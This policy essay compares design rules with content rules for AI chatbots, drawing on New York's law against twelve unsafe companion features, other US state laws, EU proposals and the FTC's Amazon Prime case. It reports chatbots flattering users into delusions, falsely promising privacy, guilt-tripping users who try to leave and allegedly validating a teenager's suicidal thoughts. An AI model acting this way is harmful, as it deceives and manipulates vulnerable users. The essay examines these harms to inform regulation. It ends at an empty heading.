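# Regulating the defaults and interface design of AI systems rather than their outputs

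## What counts as a default, an interface feature and an output

AI chatbots are programs that answer people in ordinary language. About half of American adults and nearly two thirds of American teenagers use them, for purposes ranging from homework to mental health support. In 2025 New York passed the first American rules specifically for chatbots. In 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 more bills, and 16 had become law by the end of July. These figures come from *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

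Laws on AI systems can contain two kinds of rule. A content rule forbids or requires particular outputs because of what they contain, as a ban on sexual replies to children does. An output is anything an AI system produces in reply to a user. A design rule governs how a company builds or sets up the product, meaning its settings, controls, timing, memory or general manner. For example, a law might keep chat history switched off on every new account. Whether design rules protect people better than content rules depends partly on where one draws the line between them, which is harder to do for chatbots than it was for websites.

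### The layers of a chatbot product

Every current chatbot is built on a large language model, a statistical program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains the model on an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to give it a certain manner. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) explain in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* that a company can use this later stage to make the model friendlier, more deferential or more likely to prolong a conversation. Training influences the replies but doesn't fully determine them, and JCOTS notes that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given question.

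The company gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in these instructions. The model's developer sets rules that nobody further down the chain can override, such as prohibitions on harmful content. A business that builds an app on the model adds its own instructions, such as a name and personality for the chatbot. The user comes last, with whatever style settings or ready-made personas the app offers. OpenAI fills the first two roles in ChatGPT, but an app maker can also build on another company's model. JCOTS recommends that statutes hold both companies responsible.

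Memory causes more confusion than any other layer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates three things that people call memory, and rejects both the idea that a chatbot learns from every chat and the idea that it retains nothing. The first is what the model learned in training, which does not change while people use it. The second is the current conversation, which is available only as long as it fits within the text the model can take in at once. The third is a store of logs, profiles and documents outside the model, from which the product adds selected items to later conversations. If a chatbot asks in March about the operation that a user's mother had in January, the detail most likely came from that store. The company that runs the product decides what goes into the store and how long it stays there.

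The screen and its controls are the layer most familiar from older consumer law. The company running the app designs the buttons, menus, pop-ups and notices. Much of that work adds or removes friction, meaning a step or delay that makes an action slower or more deliberate. For example, many websites let visitors accept tracking cookies in one click but require several clicks to refuse them.

A default is the setting a user gets without choosing anything. Users can change their account settings, but the company chooses the defaults. A feature is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and opt-out if it stays on until the user turns it off. ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or picks a temporary chat, so saving is opt-out. According to Joshi and colleagues, Meta AI gives users no way to refuse the use of their chats for training.

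A single trait of a chatbot can come from several layers, which matters for anyone drafting a law. Human-like cues, for example, are features that make a system seem like a person, such as a name, a voice or talk of feelings. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points to the developer's written specification for the model, which can make the chatbot more or less personified. The name and portrait come from the interface, and the recall of personal details comes from the memory store. Companion chatbots, which companies offer for friendship, romance or emotional support, combine all of these. General-purpose assistants have many of the same features, and JCOTS concludes that distinguishing the two groups in law would serve little purpose.

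### Manipulation, overreliance and dark patterns

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons. Suppose someone wants to close a companion app called Cute AI, and it shows a message begging them to stay, with two buttons labelled "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The screen contains no reason to stay, so if it keeps them in the app, it does so through guilt.

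Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer or advice when it is wrong. For example, a shopper asks a chatbot how long a store accepts returns, is confidently told 60 days when the limit is 30, and arrives too late. Nobody set out to deceive the shopper, and a law against deception would not obviously help. A link to the store's own policy beside the answer might help the shopper catch the mistake.

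Invented information and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can reinforce each other. Joshi and colleagues cite a man whose chatbot reportedly convinced him that he had found a mathematical formula that could change the world, a delusion that lasted for weeks. They link such cases to a mixture of the two problems. Sycophancy stems largely from training.

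Long before chatbots, designers used the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the manipulation to how the screen is arranged. A customer can end up with an unwanted subscription even when every price is accurate and every disclosure is present.

Joshi and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in a May 2026 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online. They list 37 patterns in five areas. Nine patterns, counting paired entries in the appendix separately, exploit data and memory. One of these is the false promise of privacy. When the researchers told Meta AI they wanted to share a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff and contractors may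 read chats. Another eight give users misleading information, including about what the product is. For example, the companion app Replika presents itself as a companion "that truly cares".

Four patterns are designed to capture attention, such as rewards for logging in every day and replies that end by teasing further content. Seven create a false social or emotional connection, such as when a chatbot describes a film that it "watched". The last nine push people to spend money. For example, Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid subscription to view.

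The taxonomy came from a literature review. The researchers collected dark patterns that earlier work had named in games, social networks and other technologies, kept those relevant to chatbots, worked out how each might appear in one, and then looked for illustrations in current products. Some illustrations came from press reports and others from the researchers' own trial prompts, which they call indicative and do not expect others to reproduce exactly. They did not measure how often any pattern occurs. One pattern, making users pay to avoid losing something they already have, had not yet turned up in any chatbot, and they had no evidence that any company used another, showing advertisements to people at vulnerable moments. The figure of 37 is therefore a count of possible tricks, not a measure of how often users meet them or how much damage they do. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the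 Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria says that dark patterns are common and shape the use of all the major chatbots, which is more than this method can support.

The CDT list also stretches the term by including hallucination, which means false information that a chatbot presents as fact. The fault there lies in the statement itself, not in the arrangement of the screen. CDT does so because it takes the user's point of view, counts unintended effects along with intended ones, and observes that training, system prompts and interface all shape what a chatbot says. A law against "dark patterns in chatbots" could therefore regulate a chatbot's buttons or its sentences, depending on which entries the legislators had in mind.

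### Four levels of rule

One way to resolve this confusion is to classify a rule by what an inspector would have to examine to find a breach.

| Level | What the inspector examines | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settings and controls | The options on the screen and their positions on a new account | Minors' accounts start at the highest privacy setting, with no training on chats and no data kept between them (JCOTS proposal) |
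| 2. How sessions run | Timing, memory and notifications | Minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours (California's SB 243) |
| 3. Patterns across many replies | A large sample of replies, scored for some trait | The default model shows only limited sycophancy (JCOTS proposal) |
| 4. A single reply | The words or images in that reply | No sexually explicit material for a user whom the company knows to be a minor (California's SB 243) |

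Levels 1 and 2 are clearly design and level 4 is clearly content. An inspector can check levels 1 and 2 without interpreting a conversation. Three of the four example rules protect only minors, so they work only as well as the company's methods for finding out whether a user is a minor. These methods, which range from estimating age to checking identity, are called age assurance.

People disagree about Level 3. To enforce a limit on sycophancy, an inspector might put a thousand mistaken opinions to the chatbot and count how often it agrees. No single reply would break the rule. The company set the model's general manner through training and instructions, and the rule applies whatever the subject of conversation, so it looks like a rule about design. But somebody has to score each reply, and calling a reply sycophantic requires deciding that the user was wrong, so the result is an average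 of a thousand judgements about content.

The answer probably differs from trait to trait. JCOTS also proposes a default model that avoids personal pronouns, and a computer can check for the word "I" without anyone having to judge what is true. For sycophancy, an inspector could use only test questions with settled answers, such as sums. That would remove much of the objection's force, but it would also make the test much less useful, because flattery may do the most damage in conversations about a user's marriage or business plan, where there are no settled answers.

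A rule can be labelled "design" and still regulate outputs. JCOTS advises legislators to target design features rather than content, but one of the design options it lists is a default model incapable of sexual, romantic or erotic conversation. An inspector could test that only by reading the model's outputs. American courts have faced a similar problem with social media. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, judges have dismissed many lawsuits over "addictive design" because the complaints were really about the content that platforms showed to children, and Section 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. However, JCOTS reports a California case that found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own outputs remains an open question.

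### The case for each kind of rule

Supporters of design rules can point out that an official can check a level 1 rule by opening an account and looking at the settings, without deciding whether a statement was true, kind or dangerous. This advantage matters more for chatbots than for most products, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, and a company cannot guarantee every sentence the way it can guarantee a setting.

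In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compared the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own policies. They argue that the harms of companion chatbots rarely come from isolated utterances. Emotional dependence and the loss of other relationships develop over months of private messages, and a moderator might find nothing to object to in any one of them. OpenAI also wrote in 2025, as 404 Media reports, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A limit on session length would therefore support a ban on dangerous replies.

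Design rules also affect companies' incentives. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) argues that no single maker of companion chatbots can act safely alone without losing users to rivals that compete for engagement. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage, but the argument is weaker because companies would still want engagement. Luria told 404 Media that chatbots have replaced the endless scrolling of social media with a suggested follow-up after each prompt. If a legislature bans a screen feature, a chatbot can often achieve the same effect through its replies, which returns the inspector to level 3 or level 4.

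Some critics of chatbot legislation accept part of this case. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) dismisses content restrictions, age verification and blanket bans as ineffective measures borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls, and a duty to provide these controls is a level 1 design rule.

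The argument for content rules is simpler because they prohibit the harm itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that in the final exchange the chatbot presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate. A legislature can forbid such an exchange directly. A privacy default would not affect it, and a break reminder would do so only indirectly, if at all. Content rules also leave the rest of the product alone, whereas a restriction on follow-up questions affects students who learn from them as well as users who cannot stop talking.

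Unlike content rules, design rules rest on the assumption that changing a feature will reduce the harm. JCOTS favours design rules but concedes that there is little scientific evidence of general causal links between design features and emotional harm. What chatbots say in a crisis is easier to measure. In one study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with only 22.2% for companion chatbots. A gap that wide suggests that many companies could do far better if a content rule required it.

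Fraser and colleagues call age checks and content moderation necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for suicide and for sexual material involving children, where a single reply can cause harm. Emotional dependence is different, because nobody has yet written a list of banned outputs that would prevent it.

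## The laws that now govern chatbot design

New York has come closest to writing a list of outputs that would prevent emotional dependence. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, effective 1 January 2027. Most of the twelve are outputs, although the law calls them all design features and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* described the bill as "design-based" when the legislature passed it. Other American laws similarly mix rules on design with rules on outputs, as do two laws that the European Commission proposed in autumn 2026.

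### New York's twelve features

The New York bill was S9051 in the Senate and A10379 in the Assembly. The New York State Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists the last Assembly version as identical to the Senate's S9051-B. That text became Chapter 368 of New York's 2026 laws, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026).

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does any of twelve things "at any point" during an interaction with a user. The last column of the table shows where each one falls on the four-level scale.

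| Unsafe feature | Begins with "generate"? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, or has human emotions | Yes | 4 |
| (b) Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Yes | 4 |
| (c) Personal opinions and emotional appeals | Yes | 4 |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Yes | 4 |
| (e) Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Yes | 4 |
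| (f) Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before | No | 2 |
| (g) Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, unfeeling nature | No | 4 |
| (h) Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general specifies | No | Open |
| (i) Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse | Yes | 4 |
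| (j) Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Yes | 4 |
| (k) Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Yes | 3 or 4 |
| (l) Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Yes | 4 |

Nine of the twelve begin with the word "generate", so an inspector would look for a breach in what the chatbot wrote or said. The ban on deceiving minors begins differently but also covers outputs, because the law defines "deceptive as to minors" as outputs that tend to deceive them. Only the memory rule is plainly about design. An inspector could test it by telling the chatbot something personal and checking the next day whether it remembers. The attorney general's power to add features could produce rules at any level, so nobody can classify it until the attorney general uses it.

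The words "at any point" matter most for flattery. A limit on sycophancy would normally belong at level 3, but New York's wording seems to let an inspector rely on one fawning sentence. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI policy, finds it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make a company liable. If it could, a company would have to guarantee every sentence its chatbot produces. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and the law does not define whether violations are counted per reply, per conversation or per child.

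Compliance with the bill became harder to check as the bill moved through the legislature. The January 2026 version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), banned chatbots from referring to themselves with "I", "my" or "me", a rule that a computer could have enforced. Legislators removed it. The January version also covered flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, whereas the final law covers all flattery.

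Design rules and content rules differ in what an inspector must read to check compliance, not in what a company must change. To obey New York's law, a company has to change the model's training, system prompt or memory, because it cannot comply by deleting bad replies afterwards. This is a reason to call the law a design rule, and Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that states are moving towards regulating the underlying design and operation of chatbots (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026). But a ban on sexual material requires the same kind of change, and everyone regards that as a content rule.

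### The restricted version as the default

The part of New York's law that most resembles a design rule is the default it sets for users of unknown age, which is separate from its list of features. The prohibition protects every user in the state unless the company doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. If the law required only the first condition, a company could avoid the prohibition by never asking anyone's age. Because the company must also check, a user of unknown age gets the restricted version, whether that user is 14 or 40. Users can opt in to the full version only through an age check.

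The approved methods for checking age are those allowed under New York's earlier law on addictive social media feeds and its regulations. Until those regulations are in force, a company must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. It may take a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

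Adults who decline the check lose a lot. For example, someone with diabetes who uses a chatbot to plan meals would have to explain the condition again every session. The law does not require companies to offer these features to adults, so a company could also avoid the checks by giving everyone the restricted version.

The law's definition of a "covered AI companion" includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps such as Replika. It covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Chatbots for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a shop's help bot that will also discuss the user's weekend is not exempt. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

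Only the attorney general can sue under the law. Besides the penalty, a court can award damages, take away profits, and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The January version of the bill would also have let injured individuals sue. If a user came to harm after a chatbot encouraged the harmful conduct, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. Common Sense Media, which campaigned for the bill, says in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that the sponsors wrote it with Attorney General Letitia James. Her office will therefore be the first to interpret the vague terms it helped to draft.

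### Objections to New York's list

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul to veto the bill. In its letter, CCIA (2026) argued that businesses could not tell in advance whether they complied, and that the bill would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. It also predicted that teenagers would move to foreign or underground services, and asked the state to protect only children under 13.

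Some of these objections are weaker than others. CCIA warned that a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" could block public health advice, but the phrase is listed between encouraging secrecy and encouraging users to refuse professional help, so a court would probably not apply it to such advice. The letter also said the new law conflicts with New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots. But the new law expressly leaves the 2025 law in place, and a company can follow both by running the crisis protocol that the 2025 law requires and withholding the twelve features that the new law restricts.

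The complaint about tutoring is harder to answer. The law bans outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, even when a user asks for them. A 16-year-old who asks which of two opening paragraphs works better wants something close to an opinion. A tutoring chatbot could probably comply by giving reasons and leaving out "I prefer", though the law does not settle whether that is enough. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child confides in a chatbot and it answers that it is proud of them for doing so. That reply might count as ordinary encouragement or as illegal flattery.

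The memory rule produces the oddest result because it has no exception for safety. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the rule may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. Supporters have also overstated what the rule achieves. Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law restricts only the use of that information in conversation, so a company may still store it.

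### The common pattern in twelve states

By 1 September 2026, twelve states had passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. Of these, New York's 2025 law and the laws of California and Hawaii already apply. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most of the twelve cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions.

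All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. They also require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and for referring that user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon call for the response to escalate if the signs are severe or keep recurring. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical best practice in deciding how the chatbot responds when a user keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving a helpline number.

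Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds duties towards minors that span the whole scale. Parental controls over privacy and screen time are at level 1. A ban on points or rewards for continued use is at level 2 because it concerns how sessions run. The duty to block sexually explicit material is at level 4. Several states also require companies to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency. This duty falls between levels 3 and 4 because a single reply that discourages a child from asking an adult for help is harmful by itself, while dependence builds up over many replies.

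California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, includes a design rule requiring break reminders and a content rule banning sexual material for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*).

Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and at least eight more state laws impose the same ban on chatbots built or advertised for mental health. Colorado's ban also covers posing as a dietitian or an attorney, among other professionals. These are clearly content rules, because a chatbot breaks them by calling itself a licensed therapist.

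How strictly a law judges the company can matter more than the level of the rule, because two states could ban the same sentence and still impose quite different duties. Most of the twelve require "reasonable measures" to keep minors away from harmful outputs. An inspector who finds one bad reply then has to examine what the company did to prevent it, such as its tests and filters, and a careful company has a defence. New York's new law instead prohibits certain companion features outright for minors. The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as about to become the first state to do so.

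Connecticut has taken a third approach. It forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This test is demanding because chatbots can produce almost any sentence with enough prompting, and how strict it is in practice will depend largely on what courts consider foreseeable. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and promised to build on SB 243 instead, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

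The result was SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. These duties do not fit on the four-level scale, because an inspector checks them by reading the company's documents rather than its settings or its chatbot's replies. They suit harms that cannot be seen in any single reply, but a company can complete all the paperwork and still sell a product that makes children dependent. Brinsa argues that a regulator can learn very little from a written policy against flattery about what the chatbot said to a particular child on a given night.

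### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills focus on accounts and screen features. The *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, or CHATBOT Act, would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents, who can adjust a chatbot to their own child in a way that a general ban cannot.

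Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *119 S 4199*, opens with findings that single out frequent push notifications, unsolicited messages, and typing bubbles. A typing bubble imitates a person composing a reply, and a company could remove it without changing what the chatbot says. In July two House Democrats proposed requiring developers to disable harmful design features for minors and regularly assess whether their products foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). None of the three bills has become law, and the Associated Press wrote in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

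Rules that rely on parents to adjust a chatbot's controls have a weakness, because parents may not know that their child uses it. YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in France in June 2026. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI tools at least weekly, while parents estimated 26%. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 14% of the AI users in that age group said they confided in it. Compulsory family accounts would close part of the gap by preventing children from opening accounts alone, but only if the company could tell that a new customer was a child.

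### The European Union and emotional dependency

The European Union has no law in force written for companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that several general laws, including the AI Act, may still apply to these chatbots. Article 5 of the act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

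The ban in Article 5 can cover a button as well as a sentence, because it depends on the technique and its effect. But to use it against a companion app, a regulator would have to show that the app materially distorted someone's behaviour and that serious harm was likely, which is difficult when the harm is a slow withdrawal from friends. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) notes that Article 5 was not written with chatbot relationships in mind.

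The Commission proposed to fill this gap on 17 September 2026 with the KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy). The Act, which is still a proposal, would set a minimum age for social media but, as Galissaire points out, treats chatbots differently. Children could keep using them, and Article 14 would instead impose duties on the companies behind companion and general conversational chatbots that minors can access.

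The central duty is to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This is a level 3 rule or close to it. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. The proposal targets the cumulative effect of such messages over months. When Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the proposal, she said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text is narrower than her description, since it leaves companionship legal and restricts the features that turn it into dependency.

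Other duties in Article 14 are easier to check. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they would have to make opting out easy. These are level 1 rules, and an inspector could test most of them in a few minutes on a new account.

By default, a chatbot also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. New York's memory rule has no such exception. Under the European text, a chatbot could presumably warn the child with the peanut allergy, or recall that a teenager had mentioned suicide the previous evening. The company would still have to store the conversation and decide which parts bear on safety, so the exception protects children but leaves them with somewhat less privacy.

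### Whether anyone can test for dependency

The main criticism of the KIDS Act concerns its central duty. Roeingh argues that nobody knows where attachment ends and dependency begins. A child who returns to the same chatbot for comfort may be fine. Problems begin when the chatbot acts hurt as the child leaves, or pulls the child away from other people. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Companies would still have to assess the risk of dependency before launch, when no child has yet used the product over several months.

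The proposal would require companies to monitor their products after launch as well. This is sensible because dependency takes time to appear, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt. A company with few staff can still run an app with many young users, and the proposal would not require it to monitor the app at the one stage when dependency would become visible.

Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly mention training, which produces much of a chatbot's warmth and agreeableness. This gap seems less serious, since the duty covers "system behaviours" whatever their origin. A company whose model became clingy with users through training would still have to correct that.

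Because dependency is hard to measure, it may be better for laws to avoid measuring it. The memory default does this by removing one likely cause of dependency, and an inspector can enforce it without deciding when a child has become too attached. New York's list also tries to avoid the problem, since an inspector need only find a sentence in which the chatbot claims to have feelings. Both approaches work only if they target the right causes. The KIDS Act's general duty would cover a cause that nobody had thought of, which is the best argument for keeping it despite its vagueness.

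### The Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act protects only minors. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a companion law for consumers of all ages, the Digital Fairness Act. It would turn the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on it.

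Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar prohibition, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and data protection law. Article 10 would bind a company that sells chatbot subscriptions through its own app, even if that company is not clearly an online platform under the Digital Services Act.

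A blacklist would accompany the general ban and name deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The Commission could amend the list on its own, without a new law, which would help regulators keep up with companies that replace one banned trick with another. This power also raises a constitutional question. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and according to the blog, there will probably be a dispute over whether an outright ban is one of them.

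The act also includes some ordinary default rules. In games and other products aimed at minors or known to have them as users, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them. The act would also expand the test for a vulnerable consumer, which now refers to infirmity, age or credulity, to include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgement. This could affect companion apps, because some people start using them after a death or separation.

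The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In the blog's interpretation, this power is the main reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Companies would have twelve months after the act enters into force to redesign their interfaces.

It is unclear how far Article 10 applies to what a chatbot says. Cute AI's exit screen is clearly an interface, and a regulator could act against it without reading any chats. The ban might still apply if the company removed the screen but the chatbot answered a goodbye by saying that leaving would be cruel, because a chatbot's conversation is arguably its interface and the company "operates" it. If courts decide that the conversation is not part of the interface, a company could comply with the act by moving the guilt-inducing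 message from the exit screen to the chatbot's replies.

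## What enforcement against dark patterns has achieved

Regulators have spent years acting against guilt-inducing buttons and hidden exits on ordinary websites, fining companies over sign-up pages, cancellation menus and cookie banners. Researchers have rechecked thousands of sites to see what changed. Most of these cases concern level 1 of the four-level scale, the options on a screen, where design rules should be easiest to enforce. Companies have generally dropped a design once a regulator or court singled it out, but many have then adopted a subtler one.

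### Evidence that dark patterns work

Enforcement is worthwhile only if dark patterns change what people do. To test whether they do, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered people an identity theft protection plan. Participants believed they would be spending their own money, but nobody was charged and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. One group saw mild dark patterns, another saw aggressive ones, and a control group saw none.

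In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. Because an irritating screen might also drive people away, Strahilevitz (2022), in slides for California's privacy regulator, also gave rates that count everyone who quit the experiment as a refusal. By that measure, the aggressive version still reached 37%, against 11% for the control group. The gap between 42% and 37% implies that about one person in eight quit during the aggressive version. A company that used it would lose those customers but still sell more than three times as many plans.

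A later experiment tested whether people can protect themselves by paying attention. As University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes, Strahilevitz and three colleagues built a realistic imitation of a video streaming service and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up. Each person made six choices about privacy, and the researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time. Some participants saw screens that nagged them to reconsider, made important information less prominent, set a less private default or required extra clicks for privacy. Several of these designs led people to give up more data, including those told to protect it. This weakens the case for relying on consumer education instead of rules.

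Dark patterns also differ in strength. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners they saw. Cookies are small files that can let advertisers follow people from site to site. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects. The paper is a preliminary draft, but if the ranking holds, a regulator with few staff should target extra clicks before brightly coloured buttons.

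### Amazon Prime

The largest American case concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. Shoppers who did not want Prime had to press a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". According to Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*, the complaint said that shoppers on a phone had to scroll or tap an arrow to read all the text beneath the "No thanks" link. The FTC also alleged that Amazon had made cancellation complex to stop members from leaving.

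The FTC relied on two general laws, the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. It did not need a special law on dark patterns. Much of its evidence came from inside the company. The FTC's statement on the settlement quotes internal documents in which Amazon staff called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and described unwanted sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer". These remarks made it much harder for Amazon to argue that customers had simply misread a harmless page.

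The FTC's case against Amazon went to a jury trial on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on the fourth day, before a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, or about $43 for each of the 35 million people the FTC estimates were affected. Two executives who were also defendants pay nothing but must comply with the order for three years (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Judge John H. Chun issued the order, which JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* calls a full and final resolution of the case.

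Under the order, Amazon must give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and tell them, before they enrol, the price, the renewal terms and how to cancel. It must also let members cancel by the method they used to sign up. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that an independent monitor will oversee both Amazon's compliance and the refunds. The FTC describes the monitor's job more narrowly, as supervising how Amazon distributes the refunds. If the FTC's description is complete, no independent person is assigned to check Amazon's interface.

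The order may have changed Amazon's interface very little. Ho's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports that Amazon told the Associated Press it only had to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it had introduced in recent years. The company had therefore redesigned the process before the trial. The lawsuit may well have prompted the redesign, but the settlement doesn't prove it. The case shows that a regulator can make a company pay for a manipulative interface. The FTC's announcement gives no cancellation rates from before and after the redesign, so it doesn't show how many more people now manage to leave Prime.

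Enforcement was also slow. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* covers a period starting in June 2019, so some customers waited more than six years for a remedy.

The FTC had meanwhile tried to apply the same principle to every seller through its "click to cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had not published a legally required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The court's objection was procedural, and ROSCA still applied, but the FTC had to go on proving its case against one company at a time. It counts Amazon as only the third ROSCA case in which it has won a civil penalty.

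### French fines over cookie banners

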